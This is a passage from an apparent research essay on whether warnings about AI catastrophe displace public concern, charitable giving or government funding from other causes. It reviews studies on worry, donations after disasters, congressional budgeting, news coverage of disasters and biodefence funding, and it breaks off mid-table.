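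*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Both could be right, because voters may stay just as worried about biased software while the officials who draw up an agenda leave it out.

One reader suggested in the essay's comments that the result might hold for people with a superficial interest in AI but not for those already committed to one camp, who often dismiss the other. This matters because committed people run the campaigns, apply for the grants and brief the politicians, and a random sample of a few thousand internet users contains very few of them.

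Even if extinction headlines don't reduce concern about bias, headlines about bias might reduce concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi could test this because some of their participants read only about immediate harms, but their article focuses on whether extinction warnings distract from immediate harms, as critics of those warnings claim.

### Frightening people about COVID-19

Ekinci and Van Lange, then at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, ran two experiments in Britain in May 2021 to test whether fear of one threat reduces action on an unrelated one. They randomly assigned participants to read either a gloomy article about the pandemic or an article about the history of doors. The first group then wrote down what worried them most about the pandemic, and the second wrote down what they would look for when buying a door.

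The pandemic article raised anxiety, as intended. On a scale from 0 to 100, its readers averaged 47 in both experiments, while readers of the door article averaged 36 in one and about 32 in the other. Participants then decided how much of a possible £10 bonus to give to charity. In the experiment on climate change, 402 people chose how much to give to an environmental charity, and in the experiment on refugees, 400 chose how much to give to a humanitarian one. Three winners in each experiment received the bonus, minus the amount they had pledged.

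Fear of the virus made no clear difference to pledges. Pandemic readers pledged 5 pence more to the environmental charity and 21 pence more to the humanitarian one, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Their stated intentions to protect the environment or help refugees did not change significantly either. The finite pool of worry hypothesis predicts smaller pledges and affect generalisation predicts larger ones, so the results support neither.

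The pledge data do not rule out a modest effect. For the environmental charity, the 95% confidence interval runs from 56 pence less to 65 pence more. The three winners in that experiment gave £15 in total, or £5 each, so the data are consistent with donations falling by about a tenth. Ekinci and Van Lange also suggest that the two psychological effects may have cancelled out, or that the anxiety may have passed too quickly. The participants who read about doors were also still aware of the pandemic in May 2021, which may have reduced the difference between the groups.

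The reading-choice question comes closer to measuring attention. Participants picked the two subjects they would most like to read about from a list of six: COVID-19, climate change, the refugee crisis, fashion, sport and online programmes. In the climate experiment, the pandemic article raised the share who picked COVID-19 by about ten percentage points. Because everyone picked exactly two subjects, the other subjects necessarily received fewer picks in total.

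The additional choices of COVID-19 seem to have replaced entertainment subjects. The number of social issues people chose, including COVID-19, rose by about 13 per hundred participants. It would have stayed the same if COVID-19 had replaced climate change and refugees instead. This evidence is weak, because the rise narrowly missed statistical significance and the refugee experiment found no shift towards COVID-19.

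Some of the study's more striking findings are correlational. People who felt closer to the pandemic, for example because they or someone close to them had direct experience of it, gave more to both charities. But that experience was not randomly assigned, and people who stay in close touch with sick friends may simply be more generous. More anxious participants also gave more to the environmental charity, but not to the refugee one. Ekinci and Van Lange treat these results as exploratory. The correlations are much weaker evidence for affect generalisation than the random comparison is against a large effect of any kind.

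### War, restrictions and the price of climate policy

Rinscheid and Koos (2023), in *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans’ willingness to support climate measures*, used a much larger sample and asked about more painful sacrifices. In April 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they asked 5,438 people in Germany to imagine one of four scenarios for the coming autumn. In the first, the war had intensified, Russian supplies had stopped and prices had jumped. In the second, there was a dangerous new COVID-19 variant and severe restrictions on everyday life. The third combined both crises, and in the fourth the war was over and the pandemic was mostly contained.

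Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how willing they were to pay more and to give up personal freedoms to limit climate change. The war scenario had no significant effect on either. Compared with the group that imagined no crisis, the COVID-19 group was 0.13 points more willing to pay and 0.15 points more willing to give up freedoms. For the group that imagined both crises, the increases were 0.13 and 0.22.

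Support for climate measures went up in response to two crises. If people had little room left for more worry, two crises should have reduced support more than one did. The increases were small, and those in willingness to pay were barely statistically significant. The increase in willingness to give up freedoms was concentrated among people who already worried about the climate or trusted the government. Rinscheid and Koos suggest that Germans who thought the state had handled the pandemic well might trust it to restrict their lives for the climate too. This explanation would not easily apply to warnings about AI, because they give people no experience of a government managing the threat successfully.

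Participants also did not have to pay anything. Agreeing to higher costs on a questionnaire is easier than paying them on a heating bill, and imagining a price rise in April is different from living through one in November.

### Telling people that a problem can wait

Some messages do lower support for another cause. In *Using the COVID-19 economic crisis to frame climate change*, Ecker, Butler and colleagues (2020) gave some Americans a short opinion article arguing that climate change would have to take a "back seat" to economic recovery. Others read an article presenting the pandemic response as a trial run for climate action, and a control group read nothing.

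The back-seat article reduced support for action on climate change in both experiments, which had 560 and 803 participants. The trial-run article made no detectable difference. In the larger experiment, Ecker and colleagues also gave one group both a warning about manipulative opinion pieces and a rebuttal. These offset the fall in concern about the climate, but support for action stayed below the control group's.

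The effect was small, accounting for only about 1% of the variation in support, and somewhat fragile. An earlier version of the study, which Ecker and colleagues describe as a failed experiment, found nothing significant. In the larger of the two later experiments, the effect on support was significant only with statistical controls for people's politics and prior beliefs. The direction of the effect makes sense, though, because the article combined frightening claims about the economy with the message that climate policy should wait.

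A warning that describes how AI could kill everyone resembles the threats that Ekinci and Van Lange used, and there is little reason to expect it to make people care less about other causes. Calling deepfakes trivial by comparison is more like the back-seat article and might well have that effect. The Center for AI Safety's statement was of the first kind, since it put extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war rather than above them.

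The same reasoning applies to critics of the warnings. An article whose headline urges readers to stop worrying about extinction and deal with real problems presents extinction as a secondary issue. If Ecker and colleagues' result carries over, such an article could reduce support for preventing AI catastrophe more than the original warning reduced concern about fraud or bias.

### Which warnings make people act?

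A campaign can also harm other causes by using the wrong message, even if it doesn't make anyone less worried about them. For example, if it spends its advertising budget on extinction when an advertisement about jobs would have brought in twice as many supporters, it misses out on the additional supporters.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

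Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. The method cannot show that, because it only ranks the messages against each other. Some theme would come last whether all 18 messages led people to sign petitions or none did. Offering people a real petition, and including a control group that saw no message, would have shown whether messages about existential risk mobilise anyone.

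The ranking also varied more than the paper's summary suggests. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth of the six themes. Mental health did badly largely because of one message about a chatbot therapist, which shows that wording can matter a lot when each theme has only three messages. In focus groups, people said they cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that jobs was the theme most likely to make people contact a politician.

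Trippenbach and colleagues did not test the distraction hypothesis, because they did not measure whether reading about extinction changed anyone's concern about jobs. They propose reducing the risk of catastrophe by campaigning on jobs and children, in the hope that public pressure over everyday harms will produce rules that also make extinction less likely. If campaigners followed that advice, concern about extinction would lead to more public attention for immediate harms, the opposite of the usual complaint, though the rules they asked for might be aimed mainly at the most powerful models.

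## Whether private donors give more or only move their gifts

Although people can worry about two risks at once, each pound they give can go to only one charity. When someone answers an appeal, the money comes either from gifts she would have made to other causes or from what she would have spent or saved. Looking at donations after natural disasters helps to show which, because a tornado makes people want to help its victims without changing how much money a cancer charity or a museum needs.

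### Giving after deadly tornadoes

In an American survey, nearly 80% of households said their disaster gifts had not affected their other giving. Such answers are not enough, because few people like to admit that they gave less to another charity. Deryugina and Marx (2020) therefore used tax records in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* They chose tornadoes because in any year some states have a deadly one and others don't, so giving in the two groups can be compared. A big earthquake abroad is news everywhere at once, which leaves no unaffected group. Between 2002 and 2017, 327 American tornadoes killed at least one person. On average, each of these killed four people and destroyed more than $50 million worth of property.

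The tax authority publishes the total that residents of each ZIP code, or postal district, claim in deductions for gifts to charity. Deryugina and Marx looked at ZIP codes in the same state as a deadly tornado but more than 20 miles from its path. People there were likely to have heard about the disaster, but it had not destroyed their homes or workplaces, so damage to their own finances would not hide a change in generosity. In simplified form, the model is

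$$\text{IHS}(d_{it}) = \beta_1\,\text{IHS}(F^{\text{near}}_{it}) + \beta_2\,\text{IHS}(F^{\text{far}}_{it}) + \text{controls}$$

where $d_{it}$ is the amount that ZIP code $i$ gave in year $t$, $F^{\text{near}}$ is the number of tornado deaths within 20 miles, and $F^{\text{far}}$ is the number elsewhere in the state. IHS, the inverse hyperbolic sine, works much like a logarithm but can handle zeros, and most places have no tornado deaths in most years. The controls remove lasting differences between ZIP codes, local trends, and national changes that affect rich and poor areas differently.

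The estimate of $\beta_2$ was 0.0028, so 1% more deaths led to about 0.0028% more giving. The percentage is tiny because it applies to all charitable giving in the state, most of which has nothing to do with tornadoes. In dollars, each death raised donations by about $2.21 million, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from less than $0.1 million to more than $4 million.

A rise in total giving means the displacement rate was below 1, but not that it was 0. Suppose that for each death, donors gave $3.2 million to tornado relief and $1 million less to everything else. Total giving would still rise by $2.2 million, and the displacement rate would be 0.31.

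Deryugina and Marx looked for losses directly in the annual returns that charities file. Charities within 20 miles of a tornado's path gained about $740,000 per death. Charities elsewhere in the state, where the additional giving came from, had no detectable loss. But the data are also consistent with their income falling by 0.0025% for every 1% increase in deaths, which is nearly as large as the percentage rise in what donors gave. Churches don't have to file these returns, and Deryugina and Marx could not test for losses at charities in other states. If a woman in Alabama gave to tornado victims instead of renewing her gift to a conservation group in California, this comparison would miss the group's loss.

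In a May 2020 working paper, Deryugina and Marx compared the effect on charities near the donors with the rise in total giving, and rejected a displacement rate above 16%. That figure did not cover charities far from the donors. The revised manuscript on the American Economic Association's website, dated August 2020, no longer contains the figure, so it is safer not to rely on it.

The tax records also leave out most households, because only about 30% itemise their deductions, though those that itemise make roughly 84% of individual donations by value. Deryugina and Marx acknowledge that poorer households may have a more rigid budget for charity.

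### Do disaster appeals only change the timing?

In a 2017 working paper, Scharf and colleagues used British data that show donations from week to week, which annual tax records can't. They followed more than 100,000 people with Charities Aid Foundation accounts, which let holders set money aside and donate it to any registered charity. They examined six appeals by the Disasters Emergency Committee, a group of 13 large aid charities.

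Over the 20 weeks after an appeal began, weekly gifts to the committee and its members were about 71% above normal, and total giving was almost 7% higher. If all the extra money had come from other charities, donations to those charities would have dropped by 4.5%. Scharf and colleagues estimated a drop of 0.8%, which they could not distinguish from zero. If the drop was 0.8%, about 18% of the extra money came from other charities.

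Donors seem to have brought forward some gifts to other charities, which would explain why these gifts first rose and then fell. It is unclear why an earthquake in Haiti would make someone give to a British hospice sooner. Only people who gave to disaster relief increased their other gifts, so the appeal doesn't seem to have simply reminded everyone of charity in general. The convenience of making several gifts at once doesn't seem to explain the change either, because it should have made same-day gifts more common. Instead, among people who gave to both kinds of charity within five weeks, 42% did so on the same day after an appeal, compared with 52% at other times.

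Scharf and colleagues explain this pattern by suggesting that people enjoy giving and that an appeal makes it more satisfying to give now than later. Donors therefore move some of their giving forward, including gifts to charities that the appeal never mentioned. Their 2022 article keeps this explanation and the main pattern.

Some charities can lose gifts even when the average change across other charities is zero. Gifts to health charities were about 5% below normal over the 20 weeks. With six categories of charity, one such result could be chance, but health charities may also compete more closely with disaster relief than religious or educational charities do. After the big annual telethons, by contrast, other charities received more money and did not lose it later, so the displacement rate is negative.

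### Gifts to charity and gifts to politicians

Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues (2024), in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, found much more displacement between charitable and political giving. In the six weeks after a foreign natural disaster, gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% and donations to political campaigns fell by 18.8%. At average levels of giving, political donations fell by 42 cents for each additional dollar given to the Red Cross.

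Political advertising shifted some giving the other way, from the Red Cross to politicians. American television markets have fixed boundaries, so people in neighbouring counties can see very different numbers of political advertisements. Where people saw more of them, they gave more to politicians, and the Red Cross received about 33 cents less for each additional political dollar.

These effects are much larger than those the same team reported in its first draft, listed as Petrova, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2020). The team revised that draft in March 2021 as Yildirim and colleagues. The last two columns give the percentage fall in one kind of giving for each 1% rise in the other.

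| Version | Rise in Red Cross gifts after a disaster | Fall in political gifts | Political fall per 1% Red Cross rise | Red Cross fall per 1% political rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 27.2% | 3.75% | 0.14% | 0.08% |
| March 2021 | 28.9% | 7.4% | 0.26% | 0.08% |
| November 2024 | 34.9% | 18.8% | 0.53% | 0.59% |

The direction of the results stayed the same across versions, but the estimated advertising effect is seven times as large in the final version as in the revision before it. An estimate that changes this much probably depends heavily on choices of data and method, so the rates of 0.42 and 0.33 are rough at best.

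The 2021 revision also added online experiments, which avoid some of these difficulties. Yildirim and colleagues asked 3,000 people whether they would rather give money to the Red Cross, give it to political candidates or keep it. A reminder of the Red Cross's mission raised giving to it by 4.58 percentage points and lowered political giving by 1.82 points, a displacement rate of 0.40. The rest of the increase presumably came from money people would otherwise have kept. A reminder about the coming elections had a displacement rate of 0.68. The experiments make it more likely that the two kinds of giving compete, although choosing what to do with a researcher's money is not much like giving away one's own.

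### How the results can fit together

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each team counted. Americans can't deduct political donations from their taxes, and accounts at the Charities Aid Foundation pay only registered charities. A dollar that moves from a Senate campaign to tornado relief therefore looks like new giving in the tax records. Disasters could both raise charitable giving, as Deryugina and Marx found, and draw some of that money from political donations, as Yildirim and colleagues found. If so, a climate campaign that relies on electing sympathetic candidates might lose money after a disaster even if environmental charities don't.

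The rate of 0.42 probably also overstates the displacement per dollar of disaster relief. The Red Cross is one of many charities that raise money after a foreign disaster. If the others together gained as much as the Red Cross, the same fall in political donations would give a rate of 0.21. Six weeks is also a short period, and some donors may have given to their candidates later.

Gifts seem more likely to displace each other when they satisfy the same wish. In *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, Adena and Hager randomly chose which of almost 8,000 German postal codes would receive Save the Children's fundraising videos on Facebook. The videos drew some donations away from similar charities. But a donor may see causes as different as politics and disaster relief as ways of improving the world. An AI safety charity might therefore compete more with other causes that appeal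 to people who want to protect future generations, such as preventing nuclear war, than with other technology causes.

Whether a gift displaces other giving also depends on its size. The median donation in the British accounts was £25, which a fairly wealthy donor can cover by skipping a restaurant meal. A £2,500 donation is more likely to make her reconsider her other gifts.

A longer crisis seems to change where people give. Jaimovich, Smith and Xu (2026), in *Do crises increase parochial behavior?*, studied English charities during the pandemic. Compared with their earlier trend, donations rose by about 16% for charities that worked regionally, nationally or abroad and by about 25% for local ones. Since both groups gained, these figures don't suggest that local charities took money from the others. But donors in areas with many COVID-19 deaths became less responsive to overseas disaster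 appeals than donors elsewhere. An appeal normally raised the share of donors giving each month by about 1.6 percentage points, and the gap between the two groups was 0.29 points. This gap lasted at least until the end of 2022, although most of the shift towards local charities had faded after a year.

The pandemic results suggest that a lasting threat can divert gifts from distant causes even while total giving increases, but they don't show that a warning would do the same. Jaimovich (2024), in *The Intensive Margin of Altruism*, found that gifts to health charities grew by about 19% between 2015–19 and 2022 in areas with above-median COVID-19 death rates, and by only 3% elsewhere. Donors were apparently responding to deaths around them. A warning about a future AI catastrophe has no victims to show donors, so it may raise little money from the general public and therefore divert little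 from other causes.

The case for a fixed budget is stronger over decades. American charitable giving has long stayed at around 2% of income, as though people set aside a fixed share and divided it among whichever causes were prominent. This ratio is too crude to contradict the tornado results. Americans deducted between $173 billion and $226 billion in donations a year, so even 100 tornado deaths, each raising donations by $2.21 million, would have increased the total by only about 0.1%. But the stable ratio is consistent with new causes raising giving for a few months before the total returns to roughly its earlier level.

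### Why foundations are different

How households respond to disasters such as tornadoes is a poor guide to how a large foundation gives, because its board usually sets a budget for the year. If the board has $500 million to give and decides in March to spend an additional $50 million on AI safety, then global health, biosecurity, grants for AI's immediate harms or some other programme has to receive $50 million less by December. The displacement rate within the foundation is 1 for that year.

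Such a foundation also chooses its cuts more deliberately than most households do. If it ranks grants by how much good they do per dollar, it will cut the weakest ones, which may do far less good than the average grant in the same field. A global health programme could lose $50 million and keep its best projects, which weakens the competing-priority objection even when the displacement rate is 1.

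The following year, the board can enlarge the budget by drawing more from the endowment. American private foundations generally have to pay out at least about 5% of their assets each year. The additional money may still come out of later grants. An ordinary donor can give more by spending less on holidays, but someone who has pledged to give away her entire fortune has already committed that money. Apart from investment returns, she can't increase her total giving, only change which causes receive the money and when. Over her lifetime, each dollar she gives to AI safety is therefore a dollar that something else would have received.

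If a warning about AI leads an investor who would have kept her money to set up a foundation for AI safety, malaria charities lose nothing. They may even gain if she later takes an interest in global health. Whether AI safety has taken foundation money from other causes therefore depends largely on how much of its funding comes from people who would have given anyway.

Comparing a foundation's grants with its earlier plans can help show whether it gave more or only moved its gifts, which grant records alone can't settle. Suppose it had announced $100 million for global health and $30 million for AI safety, and then spent $80 million and $50 million. Researchers can use the announced plan as the counterfactual, which they have to estimate for households, and $20 million seems to have moved from global health to AI safety. They would still have to check the value of the endowment, because a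 fall in share prices might have forced the cut to global health even if nobody had asked for more money for AI.

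## How public attention turns into government money

A legislature, like a foundation, usually sets a total for the year and divides it among programmes. But it can also raise taxes, borrow, or exempt some spending from its own limit. When one cause wins public money, how much other causes lose depends largely on which of these the legislature does.

### Spending under a ceiling

The US Congress decides part of federal spending each year in 12 regular appropriations bills, each with its own ceiling. A member who wants more money for one programme generally has to offset it with cuts elsewhere. In the House of Representatives, an amendment that would raise a bill's total must cut other activities in the same bill by as much, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Offset Amendments to Appropriations Bills*. Members can't easily take the money from accounts under another ceiling.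 Budget Counsel, a reference site on budget law, records a ruling against an amendment that tried to do this.

The programmes most likely to lose money to a new cause are those funded by the same spending bill. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose staff evaluate AI models, shares a bill with the government's main climate and weather agency and with the FBI. Most money for pandemic preparedness is in a different bill, alongside schools and job training. Because Congress groups agencies this way, more money for testing AI threatens climate science more directly than it threatens pandemic preparedness.

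An agency can sometimes act without a new law by reprogramming, which means moving money between uses after Congress has granted it. The Obama administration did something similar in 2016, when it took money from the Ebola response to fight Zika. Moving money this way has a displacement rate of 1, unless the first programme would have left the money unspent.

Congress can also create a tax or fee for a particular purpose. A charge on cargo pays for dredging harbours, and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 combined climate spending with new revenue. Taxpayers bear the cost, and other programmes keep their budgets. But the same tax could have paid for something else, so the displacement rate is 0 only if Congress would not otherwise have raised the money.

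### How emergency money escapes the ceiling

A supplemental appropriation is exempt from the spending ceiling if Congress designates it as emergency spending, but not merely because it comes outside the regular budget. In budget agreements in 1987 and 1989, Congress and the president promised to exceed their limits only in a "dire emergency", but they neither defined the term nor required offsets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Spending* (Saturno 2007). Saturno explains that under the caps in force from 1990 to 2002, a designation by both Congress and the president automatically raised the cap by the amount of the emergency spending. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 capped spending for 2024 and 2025 and again put no limit on emergency additions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions to the Fiscal Responsibility Act's Discretionary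 Spending Limits*.

Suppose a bill has a ceiling of $100 billion, with $5 billion for pandemic preparedness and $95 billion for everything else. After an outbreak, Congress gives preparedness another $2 billion.

| How Congress provides the $2 billion | Preparedness | Everything else | Total | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the ceiling | $7 billion | $93 billion | $100 billion | 1 |
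| As emergency spending | $7 billion | $95 billion | $102 billion | 0 |
| As emergency spending, with half of it offset | $7 billion | $94 billion | $101 billion | 0.5 |

The 0 in the middle row is correct only if the extra borrowing has no later consequences. If the borrowing leads Congress to set a lower ceiling three years later, other programmes will lose money then, and hardly anyone will connect the loss with the outbreak.

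Congress can also use a designation to help other programmes. If it moves $2 billion of the existing $5 billion outside the ceiling, preparedness gains nothing, but everything else can grow to $97 billion. Budget Counsel's *Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law* says that a separate designation for disasters, which Congress negotiated with the Obama administration, worked largely in this way. Spending that had counted against the limits no longer did, which made room for other things.

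### What the Olympics cost disaster victims

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and American television covered the shooting but not the storm. The US government sent no relief. A year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less competing news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released government aid.

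*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tested whether this happens regularly, using data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. About 19% received relief from the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, then usually the first American agency to respond to a disaster abroad, and about 10% appeared on the main television networks' evening news. Covered disasters were much more likely to receive relief, but this is weak evidence that coverage brings relief, because the worst disasters attract both.

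Eisensee and Strömberg needed something that changed news coverage of disasters without changing how much help people needed, so they used the Olympic Games. The evening news had a fixed length, and on an average day of the Games the networks ran 3.6 stories about them, which left less time for disasters. They also measured "news pressure", the number of minutes a typical broadcast gave to its first three items. On the day of the O. J. Simpson verdict in 1995, this was 16.5 minutes of a half-hour programme.

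A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. Only 19% of disasters received any relief, so the Games cut the chance by roughly a third. A disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. Other big news had a similar effect. When the first three news items ran 2.4 minutes longer, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3.

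Dividing the fall in relief by the fall in coverage gives an estimate of what coverage itself does:

$$\text{effect of coverage on relief} = \frac{\text{fall in chance of relief}}{\text{fall in chance of coverage}}$$

Eisensee and Strömberg's main estimate with controls for severity is that news coverage raises a disaster's chance of getting relief by about 68 percentage points. This applies only to borderline disasters, those that make the news when little else is happening and miss it otherwise. Averaged over all disasters, the effect is probably no more than 16 points, because a huge earthquake will get help and a minor landslide won't, whether or not the news covers them.

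The figure of 68 has a margin of error of about 50 points either way. The Olympics alone give an estimate of 110 points, which is impossible for a probability. That may be chance, or the Games may also reduce relief in another way, such as by distracting officials. Eisensee and Strömberg checked for this as well as they could, and their estimates barely changed when they removed the most politically contentious Games or the periods with the heaviest news. The direction of the effect is convincing even though its size is uncertain.

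Eisensee and Strömberg's study is strong evidence that attention is limited and that people lose aid when attention goes elsewhere, but weaker evidence about whether the money is limited too. They recorded whether a disaster received relief, not how much. A disaster declaration at that time let the ambassador's mission spend up to $25,000, and larger sums might follow. They also did not trace where the money went when a neglected disaster received none. The agency may have spent it on another disaster that year, in which case the Olympics changed who received relief but not the total.

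News coverage of one disaster seems to make coverage of similar ones more likely. When the networks had covered a disaster within the previous three days, another of the same type on a different continent was about 7 percentage points more likely to make the news. Competing subjects such as sport drew attention away from disasters, while related subjects increased it. Similarly, Swedish television's coverage of one environmental problem tended to lead to more coverage of others.

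### Money for rescue, less for prevention

Coverage favours sudden, visible disasters. The networks covered about a third of earthquakes but only 2% of epidemics and 3% of food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg calculate that a food shortage would have to kill 38,920 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. That figure is a long extrapolation from only 38 food shortages, so it's best not to take it literally. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Media Coverage of Disasters*, analysed 135 million articles from 123 countries and found that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires still get more coverage than floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

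In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American disaster spending with election results and found a related bias among voters, who reward the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 in later damage. Public attention therefore does least to increase preparedness spending, which is what people who warn of future catastrophes usually want.

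### What happened when every disease had a lobby

In the United States, patient campaigns for many causes sought money from the same agency for years. The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best studied federal research funding for 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. Diseases with strong advocacy organisations received millions of dollars more than others, according to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*. Other organisations noticed, and the number of large disease charities engaged in advocacy rose from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003.

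It is harder to say whether the other diseases lost funding. The Los Angeles Times article *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012) called research funding "a zero-sum game" and listed cervical cancer and sickle cell anaemia among the biggest losers. Best disagrees that funding is zero-sum. Her dissertation, *Illnesses as Interests*, found that advocacy shifted money away from diseases that mainly affect women and racial minorities, but also that gains for one disease spilled over to others.

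These two findings are compatible if the less organised diseases received more money but a smaller share of the total. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of this research, was growing rapidly in those years, so funding for many diseases could rise at once.

The main uncertainty is whether the campaigns enlarged the budget or happened to run while it was already growing. Best argues from congressional debates that each disease brought in new supporters for medical research. In a later chapter, *Budget Battles* (2019), she reports that disease campaigns succeeded most when the NIH budget was growing, which fits either explanation. She also finds that when medical research competed with other federal spending, it won out over more redistributive and politically controversial programmes. Even if the displacement rate among diseases was near 0, other programmes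 could therefore have lost money. The NIH shares an appropriations bill with job training and schools for poor children, whose supporters ran fewer public awareness campaigns.

Best's finding may not hold when budgets are cut. In *Advocacy's Power and the Disease Olympics*, the science journalist Virginia Hughes (2013) asked how that year's automatic budget cuts would affect the competition for funding among diseases. The economist Frank Lichtenberg thought the cuts might fall evenly and change little. Clay Johnston, a medical researcher, feared that diseases with strong advocates would keep their funding at the expense of diseases without them.

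Advocacy also changed the standard policymakers used to judge diseases. In 1984 Rose Kushner, a campaigner for breast cancer research, pointed out that the NIH was spending about $11,000 per AIDS patient and $400 per breast cancer patient. Campaigners for other diseases later complained that they received too few "dollars per death", and politicians pressed the NIH to bring funding closer to mortality. Best found that funding and mortality became more closely related over time. But the link is still weak. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens* (2024) left out HIV and found that deaths explained, on average, only about 6% of the differences in funding between diseases.

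This is partly because policymakers came to see patients, rather than the public, as the beneficiaries of research money. Their sympathy for those patients then mattered more, so lung and liver cancer, which many people blame on smoking and drinking, gained much less than their death tolls would suggest. Pancreatic cancer had few surviving patients to lobby for it. When Congresswoman Anna Eshoo asked a patient why she had never heard from others with the disease, he answered "because they're dead". Catastrophic risks have an even smaller constituency, since they have no victims yet. A standard of dollars per death would give them nothing unless policymakers also counted expected deaths, and people disagree greatly about how many to expect.

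### Who pays when the total can't grow

Almost all American states must balance their budgets, so they show what happens when emergency borrowing is largely unavailable. *The political economy of budget trade-offs* (Adolph, Breunig and Koski, 2018) divided spending in 47 states from 1984 to 2009 into eight categories and measured each as a share of the state's budget. Earlier researchers had mostly analysed each category separately, which can show that welfare's share grew but not whether the share for schools or roads shrank to make room. Adolph and his co-authors estimated all eight together, so that a gain in one share always appeared as losses in others.

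Four years after full control of a state passed from Republicans to Democrats, the share of the state's budget for schools was 7.8% larger than it would otherwise have been, and the share for Medicaid and welfare was 5% larger. When control passed from Democrats to Republicans, the share for police and prisons grew by 8.2% and the share for higher education by 6.1%, by the same comparison. Each party paid for its priorities largely by cutting what the other party preferred. Neither seemed willing to take money from public health and hospitals.

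In recessions, when unemployment rose by about two points, Medicaid and welfare gained 3.3%, while natural resources lost 4.9%, police and prisons 4% and schools 2.2%. Welfare spending therefore grew partly at the expense of schools when unemployment rose, but not when Democrats took power. Lipsmeyer, Philips and colleagues also found in *Bad times keep us together* that partisanship shapes states' budgets, but that governors of both parties behave more alike during economic shocks.

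Because these figures are shares, they cannot show that state budgets are fixed. They do suggest that which programmes lose money depends on why another cause gained it. If preventing AI catastrophe became one party's project, much of the money would probably come from programmes the other party favours, whereas the cuts might be spread more evenly if both parties wanted it.

### After the headlines

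Public alarm makes it easier for legislators to approve emergency money, waive the requirement to offset new spending, or accept a new tax. Political agreement on these measures becomes harder to get as interest fades. By 2022, for example, demands for offsets were holding up new COVID-19 money. Without that agreement, a programme that began outside the spending ceiling has to be funded within it.

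In the earlier example, suppose the $2 billion of emergency money paid for laboratory staff, and the ceiling returns to $100 billion the following year. If Congress lays off the staff, other programmes lose nothing, but the laboratories close. If it keeps them, funding for other programmes falls to $93 billion. Over the two years, preparedness has then gained $4 billion and other programmes have lost $2 billion, a displacement rate of 0.5. Over ten years under the same ceiling, the rate would be 0.9. Ceilings usually rise over a decade, but other programmes could have had the extra money too, unless the preparedness programme itself caused the rise.

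Warnings about a future catastrophe are a poor fit for emergency funding. The law behind recent spending caps defines an emergency as sudden, urgent, unforeseen and temporary, and a risk that people have warned about for years is hard to call unforeseen. Congress can interpret such words loosely. In 1999 it designated money for the 2000 census as emergency spending, although the Constitution requires a census every ten years. But without a televised disaster, legislators have less reason to stretch the definition for AI.

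Campaigners against AI catastrophe may therefore have to seek money from the beginning under the ceiling, where the displacement rate is close to 1. This seems to support the competing-priority objection, though the sums could be small. An extra $50 million for testing AI models, in a bill worth $70 billion, would take less than a tenth of 1% from the other programmes if they shared the loss evenly. The loss would matter much more if the committee took all of it from one climate laboratory.

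## Biodefence and pandemic funding in the United States since 2001

A few weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Congress has since considered large sums for biological threats five times: for biodefence after the anthrax letters, Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016, COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and a further COVID-19 request in 2022, which it refused. Public health experts often call this pattern "panic and neglect", because governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest when it ends. On this account, preparedness runs short of money because attention fades, whether or not other causes compete for the money.

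### The anthrax build-up

Much of the new research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH. Its biodefence budget rose from $33 million in 2000 to $1,658 million in 2005. In March 2005 *Science* published an open letter in which 758 microbiologists complained that biodefence was taking money from other research in their field. According to John Dudley Miller's *Scientists*, Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, who helped organise the letter, said that critical basic research was not being done.

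The signatories had counted grants and found that since 2001 the number for work on model microbes unrelated to biodefence had fallen by 41%, while the number that mentioned "favored" agents such as anthrax and plague had risen by 1,500%. One signatory, Carol Gross, studies *E. coli* at the University of California, San Francisco. She had kept her own grants but thought the effect on her colleagues was "pretty devastating", especially for young scientists, according to Jeff Miller's *Another UCSF Voice Added to Funding Protest*. The dispute is a close precedent for the distraction hypothesis about AI, since specialists objected that the most frightening part of their subject was taking funding from the rest.

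NIAID replied two weeks later, in *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), that the biodefence money was new and that its other research had grown by more than 50% since 2000. It published these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefence | NIAID other research | Growth in NIAID other research | Growth in all NIH non-biodefence research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
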